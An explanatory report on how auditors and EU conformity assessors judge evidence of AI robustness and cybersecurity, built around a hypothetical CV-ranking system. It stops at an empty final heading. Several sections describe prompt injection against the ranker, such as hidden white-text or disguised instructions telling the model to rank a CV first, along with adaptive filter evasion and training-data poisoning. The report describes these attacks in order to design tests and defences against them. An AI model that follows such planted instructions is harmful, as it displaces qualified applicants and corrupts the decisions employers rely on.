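# How auditors and conformity assessors judge evidence of AI cybersecurity and robustness, and where the evidence falls short

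## What is being judged, by whom and under which rules

Conformity assessment establishes whether a product meets its legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. European law has long required it for lifts, toys and medical devices. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, extends it to AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and the assessment includes judging whether such a system withstands faults and attacks. Assessors usually start from a file of evidence rather than the system itself. The file may contain an inventory of software components, scan results, logs, certificates, test scores and occasionally a mathematical proof.

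They must decide whether that file supports the specific claim that this version of the system, in the use its provider intends, keeps behaving acceptably under the faults and attacks it is likely to meet. No evidence can settle the broader question of whether the system is secure.

An assessor is anyone who judges the evidence. Some assessors work for the provider, the organisation that places the AI system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Others are certification auditors or hired outsiders, and some work for a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated to assess conformity under EU law.

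In a hypothetical example, a company sells a system that reads job applicants' CVs and ranks them for a vacancy. Employers upload the CVs, and recruiters read from the top of the list. The company is the provider. It built the system by downloading a language model from a public repository and training it further on records of past hiring decisions.

### Faults, attacks and attackers

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change, by accident or by attack. For example, a robust CV-ranking system places an applicant roughly where it would have with a clean copy, even if the CV is a crooked scan or has dates in an unfamiliar format. AI cybersecurity is resilience against unauthorised people who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, or to extract information it should keep secret.

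Robustness and cybersecurity overlap, which causes some confusion. Machine-learning researchers commonly call resistance to hostile inputs "adversarial robustness", but the AI Act covers hostile inputs under cybersecurity and keeps its robustness paragraph for errors and faults. An assessor comparing a research-style test report with the Act therefore has to check which of the two duties each result is relevant to.

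The Act names five kinds of AI-specific weakness. Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data, as when somebody adds fabricated hiring records to the company's training set so that the ranker learns to favour graduates of one college. Model poisoning is the manipulation of a pre-trained component. The company did not build its language model, and whoever prepared the download could have hidden a trigger phrase in it. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong output, as when an applicant swaps a few harmless words and climbs many places in the ranking. Confidentiality attacks extract secrets, such as the personal details of earlier applicants whose CVs were used in training. Article 15 does not define the fifth kind, "model flaws". A sensible reading is any weakness in the model itself that an attacker could use, such as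 a score that rises with the length of a CV.

The Act's list does not mention prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model processes to make it act against its operator's or user's intent. In CV screening, an obvious example is a line of white text on a white page telling the model to rank the candidate first. The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is broad enough to cover prompt injection, and an assessor of any system that reads strangers' documents would be unwise to treat the omission as an exemption.

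A threat model supplements a list of attack types by stating what the attacker is assumed to want, know and control, and what resources they have. For the CV ranker, one plausible attacker is an applicant who wants a single CV near the top, knows the vendor's name from the job portal, controls only their own document and has a weekend to work on it. Another is a contractor with write access to the training data. Evidence that the system resists the applicant does not show whether it would resist the contractor.

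Attackers also differ in whether they adapt. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how a defence works and changes the attack to defeat it. Suppose the company adds a filter that strips white text. Every attack in last year's collection of white-text CVs now fails, so the test score looks excellent. An applicant who has heard about the filter then writes the same instruction in black type, disguised as a line under "Hobbies". The old collection contained no such CV, so the score doesn't measure whether the system resists this attack.

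### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text below a short summary, but only the full text is legally binding.

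Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within it or in its surroundings, particularly through its interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take both technical and organisational measures, which may include redundancy such as backup and fail-safe plans. For the CV ranker, a fail-safe could show recruiters an unranked list when the scoring service breaks down. If a system continues to learn after release, its providers must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The ranker would face this risk if the company retrained it on hires that resulted from its own rankings.

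Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and, where appropriate, include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the five kinds of weakness. This list matters to an assessor because a provider that submits only evidence of prevention, such as a blocked-attack score, has not shown how it would notice a successful attack or what it would do next.

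It is debatable whether a job applicant is an unauthorised third party, because the employer invited the CV. The better reading is that the invitation covers submitting a CV but not exploiting a vulnerability to influence the ranking. A provider that argues otherwise excludes its most likely attacker from the assessment.

These paragraphs contain no numbers or tests, and they do not define "appropriate". Read literally, "as resilient as possible" sets a stricter standard for accidents than "appropriate" does for attacks, though probably no one intended this. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a paper from the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, examines what robustness and cybersecurity mean in Article 15 and why the terms are difficult to apply.

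The supporting paragraphs of Article 15 offer limited help. Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare their accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Article 15 does not require them to declare a level of robustness or resistance to attack, so an employer who buys the CV ranker may be told how often it is right but not how easily an applicant can fool it.

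Lawmakers intended technical standards to define what an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity means. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised European standard, those who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. The candidate for AI cybersecurity is the draft standard prEN 18282. Until the Journal cites a finished text, each provider has to propose what is appropriate for its own system, and each assessor has to decide whether the proposal is good enough.

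### Who does the judging

Article 43 of the Act assigns high-risk systems to assessment routes according to their purpose and the other product laws that apply to them. A system's exposure to attack has almost no effect on its route.

| Type of high-risk system | Procedure | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8: education, employment, law enforcement and others | Annex VI, internal control | The provider's own staff |
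| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider's staff or a notified body |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), in all other cases | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The product law's own procedure, with parts of Annex VII added | Depends on the product law, often a notified body |

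The CV ranker belongs in the first row because recruitment falls under employment. Annex III has an exception for systems that do not materially influence decisions, but a tool that determines whose CV a recruiter opens first is unlikely to qualify. The company therefore does its own assessment and cannot choose the notified-body route instead. It can hire an outside auditor, and a good audit report would strengthen its file, but the report would not be a notified body's certificate.

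Internal control consists of three checks by the provider, which AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, explains in a non-binding guide. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. Second, it examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the essential requirements, including Article 15. Third, it verifies that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. For the second check, AESIA advises providers to choose a suitable method for each requirement, from reading documents to running trials and tests, and to record what they did. Once the provider has finished all three checks, AESIA writes, the assessment "will be understood to have been carried out and passed". The provider must keep the record ready for the market surveillance authority,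 the public body that polices products already on sale.

No one outside the company has to review the attack tests on the ranker before the first employer uses it. The assessment therefore depends heavily on how independent the employee judging the tests is, and on how precisely the company wrote down what it was testing for.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points to a further weakness of internal control, which involves only a single assessment of the quality management system and has no equivalent to the continuing surveillance that a notified body carries out under Annex VII. The four work at DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, but write in their own name. A system that keeps learning can degrade after inspection, and a black-box model's behaviour is hard to predict from one inspection. They therefore consider a one-time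 product inspection inconclusive unless someone also checks over time how the organisation handles changes and unexpected events. The same argument applies to attacks, because attackers' methods keep improving after the assessment even if the model stays the same.

The case for the lighter route is that it is cheap, suits small companies, and leaves the assessment to the people who know the system best. The provider also remains answerable for the result. Jacobs and colleagues note that the CE marking, the manufacturer's sign that a product conforms to EU law, gives no protection against product liability. Article 43(6) also lets the Commission move systems in points 2 to 8 to the notified-body procedure, or to parts of it, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

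In third-party assessment, the provider chooses and pays the notified body, and Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have objected to this contractual tie. As one safeguard against shopping around, the provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body.

### What a notified body may ask to see

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. Points 4.3 to 4.5, which AESIA reproduces in full, set out how far the notified body may investigate beyond that documentation.

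Under point 4.3, the body receives full access to the training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant and only as far as its tasks require. If need be, this access is remote, through a programming interface. An assessor needs it to look for signs of poisoning, or to check whether the provider tested the system on examples also used to train it.

Under point 4.4, the body may require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must itself carry out adequate tests, "as appropriate". That phrase leaves the body some discretion, but the provision still imposes a duty. For robustness evidence, this is the most useful power in the annex, because a body that receives a score from a fixed list of old attacks can require the provider to run new ones, or run them itself.

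Under point 4.5, the body can access the training and trained models, including their parameters, only if access is necessary for judging conformity and the body has exhausted all other reasonable means of verification and found them insufficient. It must make a reasoned request, and EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets continues to apply.

That order works well enough for documents but less well for attacks. Somebody who holds a model's parameters can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, and so can find a damaging change far more efficiently than somebody who can only submit inputs and read the results. If the threat model includes an attacker with a stolen copy of the model, a body that can use only the public interface is testing against a weaker attacker than the one in the claim. Point 4.4 partly solves this by letting the body instruct the provider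 to run the parameter-based attack in-house and hand over the code, settings and complete results. The body then depends on the provider's diligence, because a half-hearted attack makes the system look more robust than it is. If the body still has doubts, it can cite them as grounds for a reasoned request under point 4.5.

A system that passes receives a certificate stating the conclusions of the examination and any conditions on the certificate's validity. The body then carries out periodic audits and may retest the certified system during them. Substantial modifications require a new assessment.

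The rules for AI inside regulated products changed in July 2026, when the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act. The original Act applied points 4.3 to 4.5 to these products but did not require a review of the AI quality management system. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have added the review and dropped those points. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would create the opposite gap, because for products whose own law relies on quality assurance alone, a body could have approved the organisation without anyone examining the AI system. The adopted text avoids this gap by keeping points 4.3 to 4.5 and adding point 3, on assessing the quality management system, and point 5, on surveillance.

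The same paper identifies a gap outside that amendment. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product law requires third-party assessment. The EU's medical device rules exempt most custom-made devices from this assessment, including some in the highest risk class. AI that serves as a safety component in an exempt device is therefore not classified as high-risk, or subject to Article 15, by this route.

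### When a cybersecurity declaration counts towards Article 15

Some providers can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through a different law, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. That Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software that companies sell in the EU. Under its Article 12, a product that is also a high-risk AI system counts as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions. The product must meet the essential security requirements in Part I of the Cyber Resilience Act's Annex I. The manufacturer's processes, chiefly for handling vulnerabilities, must comply with Part II of that annex. The EU declaration of conformity under the same Act must show that the product achieves the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

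The third condition requires the declaration to reach the Article 15 level, including for AI-specific attacks. Without it, a provider could show sound conventional security, such as encrypted connections and prompt patches, and claim that this implicitly covers poisoned training data. An assessor should therefore ask which evidence behind the declaration concerns data poisoning, model poisoning or adversarial examples. If there is none, the declaration may not meet the third condition.

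The arrangement does not cover accuracy and robustness, because Article 12 leaves those requirements unchanged. A declaration can settle whether the CV ranker resists a hostile applicant without showing whether it can handle a poorly scanned CV.

The Omnibus added the link to the AI Act as a new Article 42(3). This paragraph is no more generous to providers, although its wording is shorter and does not repeat the reservation about accuracy and robustness. It applies only where the conditions of Article 12(1) hold, it refers only to cybersecurity requirements, and the European Union states in the recitals that the two laws should interact as they did before.

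The link generally does not change who assesses the product. The AI Act's procedure still applies, so the CV ranker's provider would still assess its own system. Certain "important" and "critical" products, such as those that secure authentication or detect intrusions, are an exception. If the AI Act would let their providers rely on internal control, they must follow the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures for the essential cybersecurity requirements. The ranker's provider must first establish that the Cyber Resilience Act covers its product, which may depend on whether it sells the ranker as software for customers to install or only as an online service.

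### Dates and capacity

The Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, postponed the rules described here. The requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III, including the CV ranker, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. The original general date was 2 August 2026, and lawmakers said they moved it because standards and national authorities were late. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to *Art. 12 CRA*, an online copy of the provision from the law firm Hannes Snellman. Annex III providers will therefore be subject to Article 15 for nine days before they can use the shortcut in Article 12.

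If the company lawfully sells its first ranker before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to that type and model only once its design changes significantly. The company can sell further copies of the unchanged system without new certification. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An assessor may therefore see two nearly identical rankers in 2028, one with a full Article 15 file and the other not legally required to have one.

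Notified bodies' workload depends partly on the standards. If neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available when the rules start to apply, every provider of a high-risk biometric system must use the Annex VII procedure, which involves a notified body. The bodies must be ready by then, but the European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus that national conformity assessment systems were behind schedule. Lawmakers responded by allowing bodies to submit a single application for designation under several laws. They also let bodies already designated under product laws, such as the medical device rules, assess high-risk AI in those products, provided that the authorities have checked them against certain AI Act requirements. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act itself within 18 months of the Omnibus's entry into force, by late January 2028.

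The Commission keeps the public list of designated bodies. The number of bodies listed is a poor guide to capacity, because each designation covers only particular kinds of system, identified by codes in a new Annex XIV. Only three codes are for Annex III systems, and all are biometric: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Further codes describe the underlying technology, with one each for systems that process text, generative AI, and emerging technologies, including AI agents. A provider of emotion-recognition software built on a generative model needs a body whose designation covers both codes. Recruitment has no code of its own, which is consistent with its place in the table above.

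When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or when a high-risk system forms part of a very large online platform, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, is responsible for any third-party assessment the system needs. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and charge the provider. This adds a public supervisor, but the pool of qualified testers stays the same.

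## Turning the legal requirement into a claim that can be tested

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) attributes the vagueness of the AI Act's robustness requirement to the Act's breadth. The Act's obligations are general enough to apply to all AI systems, so they come without technical guidance. A provider can claim that "the system is robust against manipulation" and attach whatever test results it has. An assessor cannot judge those results, because the claim does not specify what results would support it.

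Suppose the company that sells the CV ranker submits a single test result. Its testers hid an instruction in white text in 500 CVs, and the ranker ignored it in 490. (All figures for the ranker are illustrative.) If the company claims that the ranker ignores most white-text instructions, the result is good evidence. If it claims that a determined applicant cannot cheat their way onto a shortlist, the evidence is weak, because the testers never tried visible text and an applicant needs only one CV like the ten that worked. The result is irrelevant to a claim that nobody can bias the ranker by tampering with its training data.

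The assessor should also find out when the company wrote its claim. A company that writes its claim after seeing the test results can pick one that the results support.

### The parts of a robustness claim

A robustness claim specifies the system, the behaviour it maintains, the conditions under which it does so, and an acceptance criterion, which is the result a test must reach to support the claim. A claim about attacks must also describe the attacker.

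The system boundary defines which components the claim covers. When somebody uploads a CV, the ranker's software converts the file to text and a filter removes suspicious passages. The language model then scores the remaining text, following a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions. Testers who paste plain text straight into the model bypass the converter and the filter, so their result applies only to the model. The boundary should also include settings. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the draft European standard with the reference prEN 18282, defines "configuration" as the parameters, system prompts, execution settings and integration settings that influence a model's behaviour. If the company rewrites the system prompt after the test, the product it sells has an untested configuration.

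The behaviour has to be something a tester can observe. "Ranks candidates properly" is too vague, but a tester can have the system rank the same CV twice against the same competitors, once with a planted instruction and once without, and compare the two positions.

The claim needs a threat model that describes the attacker, and the attacker's knowledge needs the most careful description. In the customary terms used by AESIA's guide to AI cybersecurity (2025), a white-box attacker has access to the model's architecture, training data and parameters, a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker has something in between. These terms describe knowledge of the model, but for the ranker, knowledge of the filter may matter more. An applicant can know that the filter strips white text even if the model is a black box to them.

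Conditions are the range of inputs and circumstances in which the claim holds, such as languages, file formats and kinds of vacancy. In its separate guide to robustness, AESIA (2025) distinguishes local from global robustness. A local property concerns variations around particular examples. For instance, a classifier that recognises a car should still do so after testers rotate the picture by five degrees, but the guarantee does not extend to other pictures. A global property holds for every possible input, so someone must define the valid range of each input feature. AESIA wants providers of high-risk systems to verify both, but acknowledges that defining the range is harder when individual features have no meaning of their own. Free text presents this difficulty, so most tests on CVs will be local, and the claim should state which population of CVs the testers sampled.

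### A testable claim for the CV ranker

In the example, each vacancy attracts 200 applicants, and the recruiter interviews a shortlist of the top ten. An applicant whose CV would otherwise rank about 80th adds an instruction to it, hidden or visible, telling the model to score the CV as an outstanding match.

The company first writes, "Our system is highly resistant to manipulation by hackers in normal use." The table pairs each part of that claim with a testable version.

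| Part | Vague claim | Testable claim (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | "Our system" | Version 4.1 of the ranker as sold, with its file converter, filter and system prompt |
| Behaviour to be kept | Resists "manipulation" | An applicant who belongs outside the first ten stays outside them after adding instructions to the CV |
| Attacker | "Hackers" | An applicant who knows how the filter works, may submit up to 100 CVs and learns after each one whether it reached the shortlist |
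| Conditions | "In normal use" | English-language CVs in PDF format, for office jobs with 200 applicants |
| Acceptance criterion | "Highly resistant" | The applicant reaches the shortlist by injection in no more than 2% of trials |

A budget of 100 CVs is less generous than it may look, because one applicant can open accounts in other names or practise on other vacancies that use the same product. Choosing the budget is part of designing the test, and the claim only has to state what the budget is.

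The meaning of the 2% depends on how a trial is defined. Here a trial is one applicant's whole campaign against one vacancy, and the attacker wins if any of the 100 CVs reaches the shortlist. If the company instead counted each CV as a trial, it could report the same 2% for a ranker that is much easier to beat. Assuming each CV had an independent 2% chance of success, an applicant submitting 100 CVs would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of getting at least one onto the shortlist.

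The testers also need to check that the injection caused the result, since some CVs reach the shortlist on merit. They should rank each shortlisted CV again without its injected instruction, against the same 199 competitors, and count the attack as a success only if the CV then misses the shortlist. Language models can score the same text differently on different runs, so a single run without the instruction may mislead when the CV ranks near tenth place. Testers can avoid most of this problem by starting with CVs that rank far lower.

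The criterion should specify the number of trials. If the attacker fails in all 20 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a limit of 2% at the same confidence level, the company needs 149 independent trials in which the attacker never succeeds.

The company has to argue that a 2% rate is tolerable for a system that affects people's access to work, because statistics cannot show whether it is. If one such applicant attacked the system in each of 1,000 vacancies, about 20 would be shortlisted at that rate, and each would displace someone who had earned the place. An assessor who finds this unacceptable can reject the criterion before anyone runs a test.

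### The applicant as an "unauthorised third party"

The standards body and the Spanish supervisor give some support to the view that a hostile applicant counts as an unauthorised third party under Article 15(5), even though the employer invited the applicant.

CEN-CENELEC define cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties", a phrase from recital 76 of the Act, although the introduction to their draft keeps the word "unauthorized". "Malicious" shifts the focus from a person's permission to their intent, and an applicant who hides instructions from the recruiter would struggle to claim good intent. AESIA states more directly in its cybersecurity guide that third-party attacks may come from users, "legitimate or not", who use the system for illicit purposes outside its intended use. The guide also counts a provider's own staff as unauthorised third parties if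 they act outside their functions.

One of AESIA's worked examples is close to the CV case. In it, a public authority uses an AI system to decide on applications for aid, and the applicants enter their own data. The provider counts any malicious input pattern that would win an applicant the aid as an attack. AESIA's guides are not binding and the CEN-CENELEC text is a draft, so a court could still take a narrower view.

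Intent does not settle every case. Applicants have always written CVs to please their readers, and one who repeats keywords from the job advertisement is not exploiting a vulnerability in any ordinary sense, even if the ranker overrates keywords. A workable distinction is between text that informs the reader about the candidate and text that tells the model what to do. Another applicant might download a CV template without knowing that its designer had planted an instruction in it. That applicant has no malicious intent, but the designer does, and acted without authorisation.

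If a court excluded applicants from paragraph 5, the company would still have to comply with paragraph 4, which covers errors that arise from a system's interaction with people. Naming the applicant in the claim is safer, because the test then covers the most likely attacker whichever paragraph applies.

### What the draft European standard adds

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, issued prEN 18282 in May 2026 and submitted it to CEN's national members for enquiry, the stage at which they collect comments. The Slovenian standards institute's edition is dated 1 July 2026. According to the cover, the document is not a European Standard and may change without notice. The drafting committee can revise the text in response to comments before publication. A provider that reports compliance with the May text therefore gets no presumption of conformity, because that text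 is a draft. An assessor should note which version the provider used and compare it with any later one.

The draft follows a sequence that helps in writing a claim: the circumstances of the system (clause 6), its vulnerabilities (7), the threats to it (8), the resulting risks (9), measures (10), testing (11) and documentation (12). For the CV ranker, the relevant circumstance is that strangers write the documents the model reads. The vulnerability is that a language model does not reliably separate instructions from the material it is meant to assess, and the threat is an applicant who exploits this. The risk combines the probability that this happens with the harm to the candidate who loses a place. The filter is a measure, and the trials test it. If the company works in this order, it will have most of the claim ready before it chooses a defence, whereas starting from the filter will probably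 lead it to test only what the filter was built to catch.

Clause 10 covers the five weaknesses that the Act names and groups the measures for each under the Act's verbs, from "prevent" to "control". A separate subclause deals with threats related to generative AI models, including large language models.

The definitions cover prompt injection, which the Act does not mention. In direct prompt injection, an attacker puts crafted instructions in the input at the time of interaction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker embeds them in data, such as documents or web pages, that the system processes later. A recruiter who uploads an applicant's doctored CV triggers the indirect kind. If the applicant uploads it through a job portal, either label is arguable, so the claim should cover both routes. The separate definitions are useful because CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example more narrowly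 than the Act does, as an input with a "small perturbation", and a hidden paragraph of instructions may not count as small.

The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk also needs careful reading. It refers to loss or disruption from an incident, and a note to the definition refers to harm "to an organization". A successful injection may cause the company no loss, at least until someone discovers it, even though a qualified candidate loses an interview. The draft's introduction mentions harm to fundamental rights, so a risk analysis that counts only the company's losses is incomplete. An assessor should send such an analysis back, because the acceptance criterion depends on it.

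#### Objective criteria and justified exceptions

CEN-CENELEC write in the scope section that the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a vulnerability-related goal. Two principles in the introduction limit how far a provider or an assessor can rely on these criteria. Under Principle 3, a provider that cannot reasonably implement a specific technique may use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation. Under Principle 4, the document aims for proportionate mitigation in line with the state of the art and does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

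Principle 4 is accurate, since no list of measures could stop every attack. Principle 3 is harder to reconcile with objective criteria, and its effect depends on what the justification replaces. Suppose the company cannot retrain its downloaded language model to resist injection and relies on a filter instead. If the filter has to meet the same limit of 2% of trials, the exception is harmless, because only the method has changed. If a written explanation can also excuse the company from the limit, the company can pass without meeting the criterion. This risk is greatest under internal control, where the company both writes and accepts the justification.

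The criteria also apply to a specific solution and goal. The filter could meet its goal of removing hidden text while the ranker still follows instructions in visible text. An assessor therefore needs a claim about the whole product as well as any findings about individual defences.

The draft standard prEN 18282 does not cover conventional cybersecurity, which CEN-CENELEC leave to other standards and established practice. An intruder who steals a recruiter's password and reorders the list has altered the system's output, which Article 15(5) is meant to prevent. To show that it has guarded against this, the provider will need evidence beyond what prEN 18282 covers.

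#### Attacker knowledge, red teams and acceptance criteria

The subclauses most relevant to a robustness claim are 11.5.4, "Attacker knowledge assumptions", 11.8, "Composite and red-team testing", and 11.9, "Acceptance criteria". Standards of this kind are sold, and the free sample of the draft gives only the headings of the testing clauses. Readers of the sample therefore can't tell whether the text under a heading requires something, permits it or only recommends it.

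An assessor with the full text should check in 11.5.4 who chooses the assumptions. If the provider does, it can assume an applicant who has never heard of the filter, and the ranker will look much stronger than it is. The subclause is in the part on adversarial testing, so the assessor should also check whether the same assumptions apply to the tests for poisoning and confidentiality, which have their own subclauses.

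In red-team testing, people play the attacker and look for ways to make the system fail. For 11.8, the relevant wording is any rule on when such testing is compulsory, whether the team must be independent of the developers, and whether it may change its attacks after seeing the defence. A team that cannot change its attacks may do little more than work through a fixed list.

Subclause 11.9 is the most relevant to the figure missing from the law. It could contain a figure, a method for deriving one, or an instruction to the provider to set its own. A single figure for all high-risk systems would be easy to check but hard to justify, because a 2% success rate has different consequences for a shortlist than for a medical device. If the provider sets the figure, the assessor has to judge the reasoning behind it as well as the result.

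### What ETSI and AESIA ask for

Other documents are available in full, and providers can use them now. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) in December 2025 and gave national bodies until the end of September 2026 to adopt it too and withdraw any conflicting standards. Its 13 principles range from staff training and design to the disposal of data and models. In it, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

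Many of ETSI's requirements are for records. Developers must keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts, maintain an inventory of assets, and publish cryptographic hashes, short digital fingerprints that let others verify that a model component is authentic. System operators must log the actions of the system and its users. The testing requirements are less extensive. Developers must test everything they release as part of a security assessment. Anyone who intends to use a released model must rerun its evaluations, so the CV company would have to do this for the language model it downloaded. ETSI recommends using independent testers but does not require it.

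ETSI also require developers and operators to ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but don't specify which attacks or how often systems must withstand them. No provision sets a numerical threshold. Indirect prompt injection appears in the introduction but not in the provisions. The recommendation to check for "unintended influence over the system" concerns operators and end-users, and a job applicant is not clearly either of these. ETSI also define "affected entities", but, perhaps through a drafting slip, as people whom the system does *not* directly affect. A company could therefore follow the standard carefully without ever considering that an applicant might attack the system.

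The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, expects EN 304 223 to make it easier to generate evidence for audits and due diligence. That is plausible for inventories and logs. For attack tests, an assessor would look to the companion document TS 104 216, which ETSI cites as guidance on evaluating systems against the 13 principles. In January 2026, the British trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the companion was still in development. Even a strong assessment under it would not establish that a system complies with Article 15. Unlike the CEN-CENELEC draft, EN 304 223 has no annex relating its content to the AI Act's requirements.

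AESIA wrote both of its guides for companies preparing for the Act before harmonised standards exist. The guides date from December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus, and AESIA planned to update them after it.

| Document | Main evidence | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Asset inventory, audit trail, hashes, logs, threat analysis, results of security tests | Nobody: the standard contains no threshold |
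| AESIA, cybersecurity guide | Cybersecurity plan, list of assets and of people with access to them, vulnerabilities matched to controls, instructions for the customer | The provider, which also defines alert levels for monitoring |
| AESIA, robustness guide | Chosen metrics, minimum acceptable values, records of experiments, fresh results after each relevant change | The provider |

The cybersecurity guide is the more useful of the two for identifying the attacker. AESIA recommends a rigorous threat model that links people, assets and vulnerabilities, and a red team that attacks the AI model with white-box, grey-box and black-box methods. In the aid example, the red team's automated tests run again whenever the developers change the model, and the team adds new attacks as they become known. Some of that example's defences would not transfer to the ranker. The aid system receives tabular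 data, so its provider can flag entries outside the expected range, but a paragraph about someone's career has no expected range.

The robustness guide covers the acceptance criterion in more detail. AESIA set out six steps: fix the robustness requirements and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide. The documentation must state the minimum acceptable values that the provider guarantees. The guide's examples give numbers for test conditions but not for pass marks. In one example, testers randomly change 5% of the words in each report given to a system that detects false police reports, then study how much the output changes. Random changes imitate careless typing fairly well, but an applicant attacking the ranker chooses the words. A good result on such a test therefore supports a claim about accidental errors but provides little evidence about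 attacks.

The guide lets a company adjust the test until the ranker passes, a weakness that matters when a provider assesses itself. AESIA notes that the company may set threshold values during development rather than in advance. If robustness proves insufficient at the sixth step, the company may return to an earlier step and change the system, but it may also revise the metrics, the experiments or the analysis. Engineers need that freedom while they are still learning what to measure.

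An assessor can accept this loop during development but require the company to date and freeze its pass criterion before the final trials. Those trials should use CVs and vacancies that were not used in earlier rounds, and the company should also hand over the results of the earlier rounds, including the failures. In AESIA's example of a system that recommends employees for promotion, the provider stores its experiments in version control alongside the versions of the model. An assessor would need this kind of record to see whether the criterion had changed.

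## Checking the inventory of software, models and data

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The list is nested because components contain other components. The CV ranker's file converter may use a library that reads PDFs, and that library may use another that unpacks compressed images. The second library is a transitive dependency of the converter. The company's developers never chose it, but a flaw in it could still harm the product.

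Providers usually generate an SBOM with a tool. Some tools read the files in which developers declare the packages their code needs, including lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package. Others examine the finished program. The two can produce different lists for the same product, so an assessor needs to know which method the provider used.

### What the 2026 guidance asks for

The general baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July with 17 partner agencies from around the world. It replaces a US list from 2021 and has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, the author's digital signature, the tool that generated it and the date. The other eight describe each component: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, relationship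 to other components, hash and hash algorithm.

The component fields matter most for security. A component's name, version and identifier let people look up its known flaws, and its hash lets an assessor check that a file is the one listed. The relationships show where in the product a flawed component sits. The licence field mainly concerns copyright.

CISA also wants the list to cover every component, including transitive dependencies, and wants authors to distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding. CISA writes that if a component is not on the list, the recipient should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw in it does not affect them. That conclusion is safe only if the list is complete.

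*Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026, adds models, datasets and other AI-specific parts to the ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM). It sorts the information into seven clusters. An assessor can divide most of the fields into facts and suppliers' statements, although the G7 group does not make this distinction.

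| Cluster | What an assessor can check | What is mainly the supplier's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author's signature, tool and version | Stage of development at which the author made the list |
| System-level properties | Components, version, connections to outside services | Use of customers' data, intended application |
| Models | Hash, identifier, architecture | Training methods, known limitations, parent model |
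| Dataset properties | Hash and statistics, given access to the data | Origin, collection methods, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | Libraries, frameworks, runtime software | Hardware in somebody else's data centre |
| Security properties | Whether a listed control or certificate exists | How well the control works |
| Key performance indicators | Results the assessor can reproduce | Robustness scores and uptime without supporting records |

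Both documents are voluntary, but the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the G7 elements overlap with documentation that the AI Act requires under Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV. A provider can therefore reuse much of an AI inventory in its conformity file.

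### Matching the list to the deployed build

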